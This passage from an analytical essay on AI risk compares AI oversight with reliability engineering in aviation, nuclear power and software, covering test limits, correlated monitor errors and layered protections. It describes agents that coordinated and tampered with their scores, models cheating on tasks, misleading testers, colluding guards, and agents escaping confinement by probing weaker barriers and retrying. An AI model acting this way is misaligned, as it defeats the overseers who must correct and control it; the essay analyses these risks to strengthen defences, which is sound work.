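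The Hugging Face attack gives evidence on both sides. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, later worked out how the agents had shared discoveries, divided up the work and tried to interfere with their scores. Detectives rarely get such an inside view of a criminal gang. But *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* quotes Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, as saying that the agents had operated "undetected for weeks". Access to their models gives developers an advantage they would lack against a human opponent, but it prevents harm only if somebody looks in time and understands what they see.

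### Avoid, defend, remedy

Narayanan and Kapoor would rely chiefly on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to plan for resilience by tracing harm through five steps: a company develops a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Restrictions on models act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the other three by helping people avoid the dangerous use, defend against the initial harm and remedy the damage.

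Take criminals who use AI to write emails that look like a supplier's and ask a company to pay an invoice into a new bank account. The model's developer can do little about this, because a request for a polite email about an invoice is usually innocent. The company can do more:

- To avoid the attempt, it keeps the names and addresses of its accounts staff off its website.
- To defend itself, it trains those staff, installs software that flags suspicious messages, and has a second employee confirm any change of bank details by telephone.
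- To remedy a loss, it arranges for its bank to freeze suspect transfers quickly, and buys insurance.

Some invented figures for a group of companies show how the three kinds of measure combine. Each fraudulent payment is £50,000.

| | Before AI | With AI, no adaptation | With AI and adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False invoices that reach staff in a year | 1,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Share that staff pay | 2% | 2% | 0.4% |
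| Fraudulent payments | 20 | 100 | 10 |
| Share of the money that banks recover | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Final loss | £800,000 | £4 million | £200,000 |

The measures in the last column are all far from perfect, but together they leave the companies better off than before the criminals had AI. The criminals will adapt, perhaps by imitating the supplier's voice on the phone, and the companies will need new measures. Bernardi and colleagues therefore describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify risks, choose responses, and check whether they worked. They warn that AI may change faster than institutions can complete the cycle. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were well known.

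Governments have also been slow to pay for resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that it requires laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with an order. The schools, hospitals and power grids with the weakest defences are among the least able to strengthen them alone.

### Harms that nobody can remedy

Resilience seems to presuppose a harm that people can recover from. They recovered from the 1988 Morris worm, a student's program that spread out of control and disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* describes the worm as a lucky shock because it led institutions to prepare for deliberate attacks. An engineered pandemic could also lead people to prepare, but only after it had killed many of them. In the terms of the fraud table, none of that loss could be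 recovered. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that even a brief failure to interrupt some harms may make them permanent.

Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that resilience, as they use the word, includes preventing harm after a dangerous capability has spread. A terrorist with instructions from an AI still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can require companies that make DNA to screen their orders, and can track dangerous substances. These measures work before anyone falls ill, including against terrorists who don't use AI. The reply is convincing for pathogens as long as those physical steps remain difficult. It also allows for restrictions on models, since even a few months' delay would give defenders time to prepare. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as an addition to such restrictions.

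The reply is weaker if the danger is an AI that takes power itself. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objects to setting such risks aside and denies that control is enough without alignment. The asteroid comparison supports the objection to setting risks aside in one respect, because astronomers knew they had seven years to resolve the question, while nobody knows how long researchers have to do the same for AI.

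Narayanan and Kapoor also cautiously favour releasing models openly, so that defenders everywhere can use them and power is not concentrated in a few companies. They admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they want policymakers to be ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model from everyone who has downloaded it. Restrictions are easier to undo, although Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restrictions would keep growing. In their own example, the American government restricted encryption software because it might help criminals, and courts and later administrations removed the restrictions. If the aim is to keep mistakes fixable, openly releasing a highly capable model needs stronger evidence of safety than temporarily delaying its release does.

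## Whether small failures and tests can warn of an irreversible one

People made most hazardous industries safer by learning from recoverable mistakes how to avoid irreversible ones. In 1896 the glider pilot Otto Lilienthal lost control, fell and broke his neck. Orville and Wilbur Wright wanted to avoid his fate, so they spent years learning to control gliders before they added an engine. They flew the gliders from the ground like kites, stayed low once they climbed aboard, and tested model wings in a wind tunnel they had built. Even so, Orville crashed during a 1908 demonstration and killed his passenger, and airlines had decades of further accidents before they reached their present level of safety.

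The Wright brothers could learn about aeroplanes from small failures with kites because air acts on both in much the same way. Boaz Barak expects AI developers to learn similarly from accidents that do limited harm. Steven Byrnes doubts this because an AI that could take power would face choices no earlier AI had faced. They disagree about whether survivable AI failures will have the same causes as an unsurvivable one.

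### Situations too dangerous to test

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". He classes a situation as dangerous if it gives an AI an option with a real chance of permanently ending human control, and as safe otherwise. Developers can train and test the AI only in safe situations, but it has to refuse the option in dangerous ones. If it doesn't, nobody will be able to retrain it. Each later model will also have to refuse the first time it meets such an option.

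The same problem exists on a smaller scale. A hospital can let an agent practise on a copy of its patient records as often as it likes. But if it has no backup, it can't find out how the agent treats the real records without putting them at risk.

Carlsmith does not think the problem is hopeless. He is confident that his friend Bob would not shoot him if he handed Bob a gun, although Bob has never had the chance. Engineers also landed people on the moon at the first attempt. But both examples depend on knowledge gained in other situations. Carlsmith knows Bob, has learned a lot about people in general, and admits that the threat of prison helps. The moon engineers had rehearsed much of the flight and could calculate most of the rest.

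His better argument is that developers can gather much more evidence about an AI than psychologists can about a person. Psychologists can run only a few slow experiments, within ethical limits. A developer can test an AI in an enormous number of situations, find one in which it behaves badly, and repeat it with one detail changed each time until the cause is clear. Carlsmith imagines a button that displays a summary of an AI's behaviour in every situation that developers can safely test. They could press it after each stage of training to see what each change does. He thinks people may soon have better grounds to trust an AI of roughly human ability with great power than to trust a human with it. He acknowledges that this is a low bar, because he would not want to give any human the option of taking over the world.

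He then lists five things that make the problem harder. First, developers may misjudge what they see even in a safe test, for instance by rewarding a program that only looks correct. Second, they may recognise bad behaviour and still fail to train it away, as with jailbreaks. Third, some safe tests aren't possible, because the task takes many months or depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. More tests become unsafe as AI improves, since a strong AI may be dangerous in a situation where a weak one is not. For example, an AI that is good enough at hacking could escape from almost any computer with a network connection. Fourth, developers understand little of what happens inside a model. Fifth, and most worrying to him, the AI may be trying to mislead the people who test it. In a talk on the same subject, Carlsmith (2025) contrasts this with a nuclear plant, which may be hard to make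 safe but isn't trying to be unsafe.

It is also unclear which small failures matter, because researchers do not yet know which flaws in training lead to which dangerous behaviour. Carlsmith notes that an AI rewarded in training for cheating on its tasks will not necessarily try to seize power when it can. That is mildly reassuring about the cheating developers already see, but it also makes the cheating less useful as a warning, because a developer who stops it may not have fixed whatever would make the AI dangerous later.

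### What a run of successes proves

Rare failures are hard to rule out even if the tests match real use perfectly. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs n independent trials without a failure, where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, n is roughly 3/p, so showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

For critical aircraft equipment, the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To show this by the same rule, testers would have to run one copy for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. In a 1993 paper for NASA, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that should fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers would wait over a million years on average for one copy to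 fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies running at once.

Engineers also fix the faults they find during testing, which should make the system more reliable. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to check how much this helps. One program gave a wrong answer 98% of the time after its first repair and less than 0.1% of the time after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but finding the last fault would take over 300,000 years. The results for the other five programs were no more encouraging.

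The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data from some large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. Nobody would find a particular fault of this kind by watching one machine, but if a company ran 10,000 copies of an agent with such a fault, it would cause about two errors a year across all the copies. A repair may also introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and the only way to rule that out by testing is to start counting failure-free running time again from zero.

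Littlewood and Strigini also ask what someone should believe about a system that has run for some time without failing. Assume that failures come at random at a constant but unknown rate λ. The observer starts with a flat prior, which means treating every possible rate as equally plausible. A system with rate λ runs for t₀ hours without failing with probability e^(−λt₀), so each failure-free hour shifts the observer's belief towards lower rates. Averaging over all the rates gives the probability that the system will run for a further t hours:

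P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is one half, of another 9,000 one in ten, and of another million about one in 1,000. An observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds to a billion more.

An observer may have good reasons to expect a low failure rate before testing, such as a simple design. The formula then gives a more favourable answer, but most of the confidence comes from those reasons, not the tests. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. That person must be almost that confident before the tests begin.

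A company's record has the same weakness. If a method of building systems has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no view of how good it was, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). For a developer that has released nine models without a catastrophe, the formula gives a ten in eleven chance that the tenth will also avoid one. Nine successes on their own therefore prove little, even if the tenth model resembles the others. The remaining one in eleven is not an estimate of the danger from the tenth model, because observers already know something about AI models.

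AI developers have one advantage over aircraft makers. Butler and Finelli found that testing is less of a problem if a system acts rarely and can be run much faster than real time. A flight computer that responds ten times a second needs over a million years of tests to meet their standard, while a system that responds once a month needs 16 days if each response takes a tenth of a second to test. An AI agent's tasks take far longer than that, but a developer can run thousands of practice tasks at once. For many ordinary uses, 30,000 tests would be affordable.

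Faster computers have already changed the testing of ordinary software in this way. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found it still valid, although testers could by then simulate far more hours of use. The main doubts had shifted to whether the simulated conditions and the program that checked the results could be trusted. AI developers face both doubts, and the second is Carlsmith's worry about misjudged behaviour.

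### When the tests are the wrong sample

All these calculations assume that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Distribution shift breaks that assumption. Let q be the share of real tasks that are unlike anything in the tests. Then:

failure rate in use = (1 − q) × rate on familiar tasks + q × rate on unfamiliar tasks

A clean test record only supports an upper limit on an agent's failure rate for familiar tasks, meaning tasks like those in the tests. Suppose an agent has passed 30,000 tests, so its developer is confident that it fails on fewer than one familiar task in 10,000. If one customer task in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the agent fails on half of these, they alone add one failure in every 2,000 tasks, which is five times the limit the developer thought the tests had established. A million more tests on familiar tasks would not reveal this problem. The developer also needs to check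 that the tests are independent, because 30,000 slight variations on 100 tasks provide much less evidence than 30,000 different tasks.

Carlsmith's dangerous situations are all unfamiliar in this sense, because developers leave them out on purpose. To learn about them from tests, developers need some reason to think the AI will behave the same way in those situations as it does in the tests.

In many kinds of engineering, tests can predict normal use because physical behaviour is continuous. A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold five, so engineers can overload a sample and be confident about lighter loads. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software lacks this continuity. A program usually fails because of an unusual combination of events rather than a heavy load. Jailbreaks are similar, since a prompt that defeats a language model's safeguard need not be more demanding than the prompts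 the model handles well. Littlewood and Strigini add that the same operating system may be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to predict its reliability at one site from tests at the other. Hospitals had this problem with Epic's sepsis tool.

Carlsmith proposes practising on safe changes. He imagines an AI that could do its tasks more easily by pressing a button that gives it more computing power. Its developers want it never to press the button, but they cannot test it with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They can train it with other people, excluding fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills, and then check whether it presses the button when it first meets each of these groups. If it doesn't, and it isn't trying to deceive anyone, there is little reason to expect it to press the button with Dolphins fans.

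This is a sensible way to study how behaviour carries over, and AI companies could do much more of it. It is convincing in the example because one team's fans are so much like another's, but an AI's step from having no real power to having a great deal may not resemble any step that developers can practise. Carlsmith accepts this, and suspects that some of the uncertainty will remain whatever researchers do.

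He does suggest ways to make the step smaller. Developers should improve a model's abilities while it is still confined, study the improved model there, and only then give it more freedom. If they change both at once, they will still be learning about the new model when its mistakes become dangerous. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, also argues against Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI needs to behave safely only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every imaginable one. A company can reduce the number of these situations by limiting what it uses the AI for, which is also the purpose of Khlaaf's defined operating conditions. A fair sample of tasks is much easier to collect for an agent that only repairs software than for one that runs a business.

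If developers respond to a bad test result by training the model to pass, they may only teach it to hide the behaviour. Carlsmith thinks this is much less likely if they keep the test out of training and use it only to check the finished model. This protection weakens if they reject one model after another until one passes, because a model that hides the behaviour well can also pass.

### How aircraft makers trust what they cannot test

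Modern airliners appear to be about as safe as their makers intended, although no test could have shown this in advance. The target for a critical system is one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if 1,000 aircraft each have one such system over a working life of 30 years, the target allows about a one-in-ten chance of a single failure across the fleet. That is not unreasonably strict, because each aircraft has many such systems and their risks add up.

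Part of the answer is the rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe. Suppose an aircraft has two pumps, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Engineers can't test for a rate that low, but they can show that each pump fails no more than once in 100,000 hours by running 100 copies of it for about four months, or 300,000 hours in total, without a failure. They can then calculate the rate at which both fail, as long as they have grounds to believe that the failures are unrelated.

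Engineers often have grounds to assume that parts that wear out will fail independently. They cannot assume this for copies of a program, which all contain the same mistakes. Writing separate versions helps less than one might expect, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish whether two versions fail independently when failures are very rare, because this would take as much testing as measuring the low failure rate directly.

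Aircraft makers therefore rely on how they design and check the software. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers should choose a design partly for how easily they can check it, with few interacting parts and simple relations between their failures. Littlewood and Strigini describe two related habits, keeping designs simple and changing as little as possible from one trusted design to the next. Neither habit proves a failure rate. They paraphrased the aviation software standard of the time as requiring a very low probability of failure and then, since nobody could prove it, accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". Yet the method seems to have worked, since Bloomfield and Rushby found that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check software against its requirements. The evidence comes from the many years that large fleets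 have since flown.

AI companies have some of what they need for small failures and tests to warn them of an irreversible failure. They run many copies of a model and can record everything the copies do, so experience accumulates quickly. They can also release a model to a few customers before the rest and withdraw it if it misbehaves. They can design systems so that an agent does serious harm only if two protections fail, although two copies of the same model would be a poor choice for those protections.

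Advanced AI systems are not simple, and they do not change slowly. A network with billions of learned numbers is close to the opposite of what Johnson and Butler recommend, and developers may replace it within months. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers have no agreed measure of how similar two pieces of software are, so they cannot say how far one program's record supports confidence in the next. This is at least as hard for AI models, because a change in training may alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. Even an excellent record would need careful interpretation. The Bell company's American telephone switches reportedly met their limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

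When nobody can demonstrate that a system meets a requirement, Littlewood and Strigini see two honest choices. Society can decide not to use the system, or it can openly accept a less strict requirement, at least at first, as a political decision about acceptable risk. The second choice is reasonable where people already do the work badly. In their example, a moderately reliable surgical robot could save lives because human surgeons also make mistakes. The same reasoning could justify using an AI agent that makes some recoverable errors in hospital paperwork, but it cannot justify accepting a small chance of permanent catastrophe, because there is no existing rate of such catastrophes for the AI to improve on.

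### Fifty years of reactor predictions

Nuclear engineers estimate how often a reactor core will melt by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves, power supplies and operators. The American government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the figure at about one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly that long in total, so at that rate about one core should have melted. Five have melted, in three major accidents: one core at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011.

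Core melts have therefore been three to five times as frequent as the study predicted, depending on whether one counts accidents or cores. That error is not terrible for calculations about such rare events, and it is hard to distinguish from bad luck. If the true average were one accident in the whole period, three or more would still happen about 8% of the time. The comparison is also rough because the study examined only American designs, and the Chernobyl reactor was very different. Operators also changed their plants after each accident, so the average over 50 years may overstate the danger from a reactor today.

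The five core melts happened in only three accidents, which matters more than the exact rate. At Fukushima, one tsunami disabled the power supplies that several reactors needed, and three cores melted within a week. A calculation that treated the reactors' failures as independent would have put the chance of this close to zero. Engineers had measured the reliability of pumps and valves well, but they were much less sure how high the sea could rise or what else a flood would disable.

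Despite this experience, British nuclear requirements have become more demanding. The Sizewell B plant needed a protection system that would fail at most once in every ten million times it was needed. For a later British design, the figure was one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini found this discouraging because engineers had not become 100 times better at showing that a system meets such a requirement.

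AI developers cannot yet make even an estimate like the one from 1975, because they have no measured failure rates for the parts of a model. They could estimate the reliability of the equipment around it, such as network barriers and automatic shutdowns. But they would need another way to estimate the probability that an agent will try to get past that equipment, and that probability might matter more than all the figures they could measure.

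### Evidence that would settle the point

The most direct evidence would be a record of whether low-stakes tests have predicted serious incidents. Before releasing a model, its developer could record how often it cheats on practice tasks, exceeds its permissions or misreports its work. Outsiders could later compare these rates with the number of serious incidents per million tasks after release. If the models with the worst test results also had the highest incident rates, small failures would have some value as warnings.

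The record would have to include the tasks on which nothing went wrong, for the reason Perrow gives about accident investigators. It would also have to show what the developer changed in response to the results, since a correct warning that leads to a successful repair will look like a false alarm. OpenAI has reported that one of its models for long tasks failed in ways the company's tests had missed. This counts against the tests, but one case is weak evidence without a count of the failures the tests did catch.

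Software engineers missed a similar opportunity. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that hardly anyone had recorded how well the methods for building reliable software worked, even after 20 years of growing use. Nobody was counting how often a supposedly proved property turned out to be false. AI companies could avoid this mistake with little effort, since they already log what their agents do.

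Serious AI incidents, like serious reactor accidents, may be too few to support a firm conclusion. Researchers could get more data by studying failures of varying severity. They could test whether cheating on practice tasks predicts attempts to get past access limits inside the company, and whether those attempts predict attacks on outsiders. If each kind of failure predicted the next, it would be more reasonable to expect the pattern to extend to slightly more serious failures.

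A large improvement in ability would best test Barak's view against Byrnes's. If results from one generation of models predicted the incidents involving a much more capable one, that would strongly support Barak's expectation that developers can learn as they go. If the predictions worked among models of similar ability but failed whenever ability rose sharply, Byrnes would have the better case, because that is when developers would most need the warning.

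## Whether layers of protection hold when the hazard is itself an agent

Two aircraft pumps will rarely fail in the same hour unless a common cause makes both fail. Defence in depth applies this reasoning to protections of every kind. If each layer misses a small share of dangers, several layers together should miss almost none. David Robinson wants AI companies to have redundant safeguards for this reason, and Narayanan and Kapoor would put extra money into protections outside the model. Yudkowsky is much more doubtful, at least about plans to control AIs by setting them against each other. He thinks their proponents imagine the AIs will simply give up.

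Layers of protection are attractive because multiplying their failure rates gives a small chance that all of them fail. This calculation is valid only if the layers fail for unrelated reasons, which engineers can often arrange, and if the hazard does not choose where to strike, which is true of a fire. Both conditions may fail with an AI agent. A company may use the same model to do the work and to check it, and an agent trying to finish a task may look for another route when a barrier blocks it.

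### How a shared cause defeats an extra layer

Suppose a company has two monitoring programs, each of which misses 1% of an agent's dangerous actions. If their misses are unrelated, both programs miss 0.01 × 0.01 of those actions, or 1 in 10,000.

Nuclear risk assessments often correct for shared causes with the beta-factor model. It divides each layer's failures into those with a cause of their own and those with a cause that disables every layer at once. If q is the chance that one layer fails and β is the share of its failures that have a common cause, two layers fail together with probability:

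βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q at 1% and β at 10%, this comes to 0.001 + 0.000081, or about once in 925. Adding a third monitor with the same weakness improves this only to about once in 1,000, whereas three independent monitors would all miss together once in a million. Halving the share of common causes would help the company more, because two monitors would then miss together only about once in 1,700.

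To use the formula, the company needs to know β, which it can estimate for failures this frequent by planting 100,000 dangerous actions and counting how many get past both monitors. About ten would get past if the monitors failed independently and about 108 if β were 10%, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. This method does not work for very rare failures, and Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that arguments without experiments are too weak to justify assuming independence in such cases.

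### Programmers who make the same mistakes

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program. A computer would run all the versions and take the majority answer. This method, called N-version programming, works best if the versions fail on different inputs.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this idea. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. They all used the same specification, which the experimenters had already corrected after an earlier trial. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and the experimenters then ran it on a million more.

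Of the 27 programs, 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. If the failures had been unrelated, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed. Having students at two universities write the programs did not prevent this, since all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared at both. For example, three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, but several students forgot this and checked for only one.

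About half of the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If testing does have this effect, more testing could make layers fail less often but in more similar ways. Knight and Leveson also warned that their result came from one small program and did not show that N-version programming was useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing the experiment.

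Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the same kind of entry test. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake, which appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

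Voting still reduced failures, from 387 for an average program to 131 for an average group of three. But one very bad program accounts for more than half of the 387, and any two sound programs can outvote it. When two programs in a group had the shared geometrical fault, they outvoted the sound one, so the worst groups still failed 419 times, close to the 429 failures of a single program near the bottom of the ranking.

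Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks, with 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages. Combining five programs by voting raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of language or instructions.

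### Shared errors in AI reviewers

AI companies also use language models to judge the work of other models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. By chance, they would have done so a third of the time, because each question had three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models, even those from different companies.

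Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview, but when each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If one model underrated an applicant, other employers' models were likely to do so too. Similarly, a dangerous action that one monitor misses may get past the next.

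In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend in 130 models. The more capable the models were, the more alike their mistakes were. The researchers corrected for the agreement that arises when two accurate models are both right. They also compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, so that resemblance between models from the same developer would not affect the result.

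Researchers can express this loss of independence as an effective number of judges. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on sentence-comparison questions that 100 people had each answered. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when independence predicted fewer than one. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. By the formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 2.6.

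Newer models still make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each model chose the better of two answers 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. The three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. If two monitors each missed 1% of dangerous actions and their misses had the same correlation, both would miss about one dangerous action in 177, compared with one in 10,000 if their misses were independent.

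That last figure is only an illustration, because none of these experiments had models watch an agent for dangerous actions. Some of the shared errors may also not be real errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judging model. Possible explanations include similar training, but also that the human raters whose scores counted as correct were following unstated conventions. Human forecasters share errors too, but their errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, while *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average of 0.77 among three models.

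A company can get more independence by adding reviewers that are weaker but different. Hossain and colleagues added five small, freely available models to six leading ones, and the group's effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The accuracy of its majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, and the three strongest models alone did better, at 93.3%. For safety, though, a company can stop whenever its reviewers disagree instead of taking a majority vote. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, which turned red whenever the programs disagreed. Under this rule, a weak monitor can be useful if it catches some of what the strong one misses, provided that stopping is safe and there aren't too many false alarms.

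Correlated errors also matter outside any one company. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) gave seven models 64 financial scenarios and found that more capable models made more similar errors. If many traders rely on such models, they may all make the same mistake at once, even if they use different suppliers. Protections that do not involve a language model, such as a limit on the size of a trade, are less likely to fail for this reason.

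### A hazard that chooses where to strike

Suppose an agent could leave its isolated computer by either of two routes. The company's protections miss 1% of attempts on one route and 40% on the other. If attempts are split randomly and evenly between the routes, the protections miss 20.5% of them. If the agent knows which route is weaker and always takes it, they miss 40%. Perfecting the stronger protection would lower the miss rate for random attempts to 20%, but the rate for the agent that knows the weaker route would stay at 40%.

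Terrorism analysts have already faced the problem of a hazard that is itself an agent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials adapted a risk formula that multiplied threat, vulnerability and consequence, where threat was the probability of an attack. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected that this probability changes with the defences, because attackers choose targets partly by looking at how they are defended. A guard at one building may lead attackers to choose another. The same year, the US National Research Council criticised the government's assessment of bioterrorism for treating terrorists' decisions like chance events. It recommended models of opponents who adapt, and advised against using the assessment for decisions until it was corrected.

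This criticism applies even if the AI agent is not hostile. When a command fails, an agent trying to complete a task may try a different one, and over many attempts it will tend to find the weaker route. But current agents also give up, misunderstand their surroundings and overlook easy routes. If an agent found the weaker route half the time and otherwise chose at random, the protections in the example would miss about 30% of attempts. A risk assessment for an agent therefore has to include its ability to search for weaker routes, which changes with each new model.

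Agents can also try again. A barrier that misses 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of letting through at least one of 100 independent attempts. Getting past two such independent barriers should take 10,000 attempts on average. But if the agent can tell when it has passed the first barrier and resume from there, it needs about 100 attempts per barrier, or 200 in all. Multiplying the two miss rates would then badly overstate the protection.

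Unlike a burglar, who may go to prison after a failed attempt, an agent may get only an error message and can try again. The company can change this by shutting the agent down when staff notice a blocked attempt. If staff notice half of the blocked attempts on a single barrier and shut the agent down the first time they notice one, its chance of getting through falls from 63% in 100 attempts to about 2%, however many attempts it would otherwise make. This works only if the shutdown covers every copy working on the same task and the copies cannot pass on what they learned.

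Small flaws deserve more attention when something is searching for them. Yudkowsky repeats the computer scientist Ed Felten's example of the many companies that emailed customers from an invented address at donotreply.com, a domain none of them owned. They assumed that nobody would read the replies, but someone registered the domain and began to receive misdirected messages, some with copies of bank statements. For a similar reason, the developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, treat every crash as a possible security flaw without waiting to find out how an attacker could use it.

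Bloomfield and Rushby describe another approach, which does not require a probability of attack. The owners of a nuclear plant define a design basis threat, the most dangerous opponent that the plant must withstand, and build the defences to match. Bloomfield and Rushby think it may be hard to list enough threats to cover the uses of AI. The task is easier for a single isolated computer, because an AI company can let its most capable model search for a way out under close supervision. The result applies only to that model, so the company has to repeat the test when it trains a more capable one.

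### Insiders who are all alike

A two-person rule protects a nuclear weapon because most people in the armed forces are loyal and two disloyal people would have to find each other. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would misuse access to a company's most sensitive systems. A company with 10,000 employees would have about ten such people, but the chance that two employees chosen at random would both misuse their access is about one in a million.

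Now suppose the company replaces its employees with 10,000 copies of one model, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance that training has made the model willing to misuse its access. Most likely, no copy would misuse it. But if one copy would, the others probably would too in the same situation, so requiring two copies to approve each action leaves the risk close to one in 1,000.

Copies of a model have some use as reviewers because they receive different instructions and see different information, so one may notice another's slip. This fits the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, in which programs from a single model achieved a small part of the possible improvement. But a second copy is much weaker protection against a disposition that both copies have.

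Reviewers from other companies are better but may still be biased. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of many others, without showing them the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model from Alibaba approved 71% of a small Qwen model's answers but only 67% of those from a more accurate Meta model. Employers worry about the same favouritism when they choose two people to check each other.

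Yudkowsky fears that AIs set to guard one another might also cooperate against their owners. He cites theoretical work on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Standard theory predicts betrayal in a single game, but researchers have proved that some idealised programs could cooperate reliably. The proof is little evidence of how present models would behave, but it is a reason not to assume that rivalry between AIs will keep them honest.

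Insider rules usually limit each person separately, which suits a workforce where a few people are dishonest. A bank might let each clerk transfer up to £10,000 a day without approval. If it gave the same limit to 10,000 copies of a model, together they could move £100 million in a day. The bank therefore needs a combined limit for all the copies and a way to suspend them all at once.

Vetting is the part of insider protection where AI companies have an advantage, because a developer can test a model far more thoroughly than an employer can investigate a job candidate. Developers can also justify putting far more work into vetting, because the results apply to every copy of the model. This is a good reason to trust a well-tested model more than a human insider in the same position, as long as the model behaves in real use as it did in the tests.

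### Tests that a model can recognise

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests. The cars used their pollution controls fully during the test and less on the road, where some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would not have exposed this, because the cars could detect the test each time.

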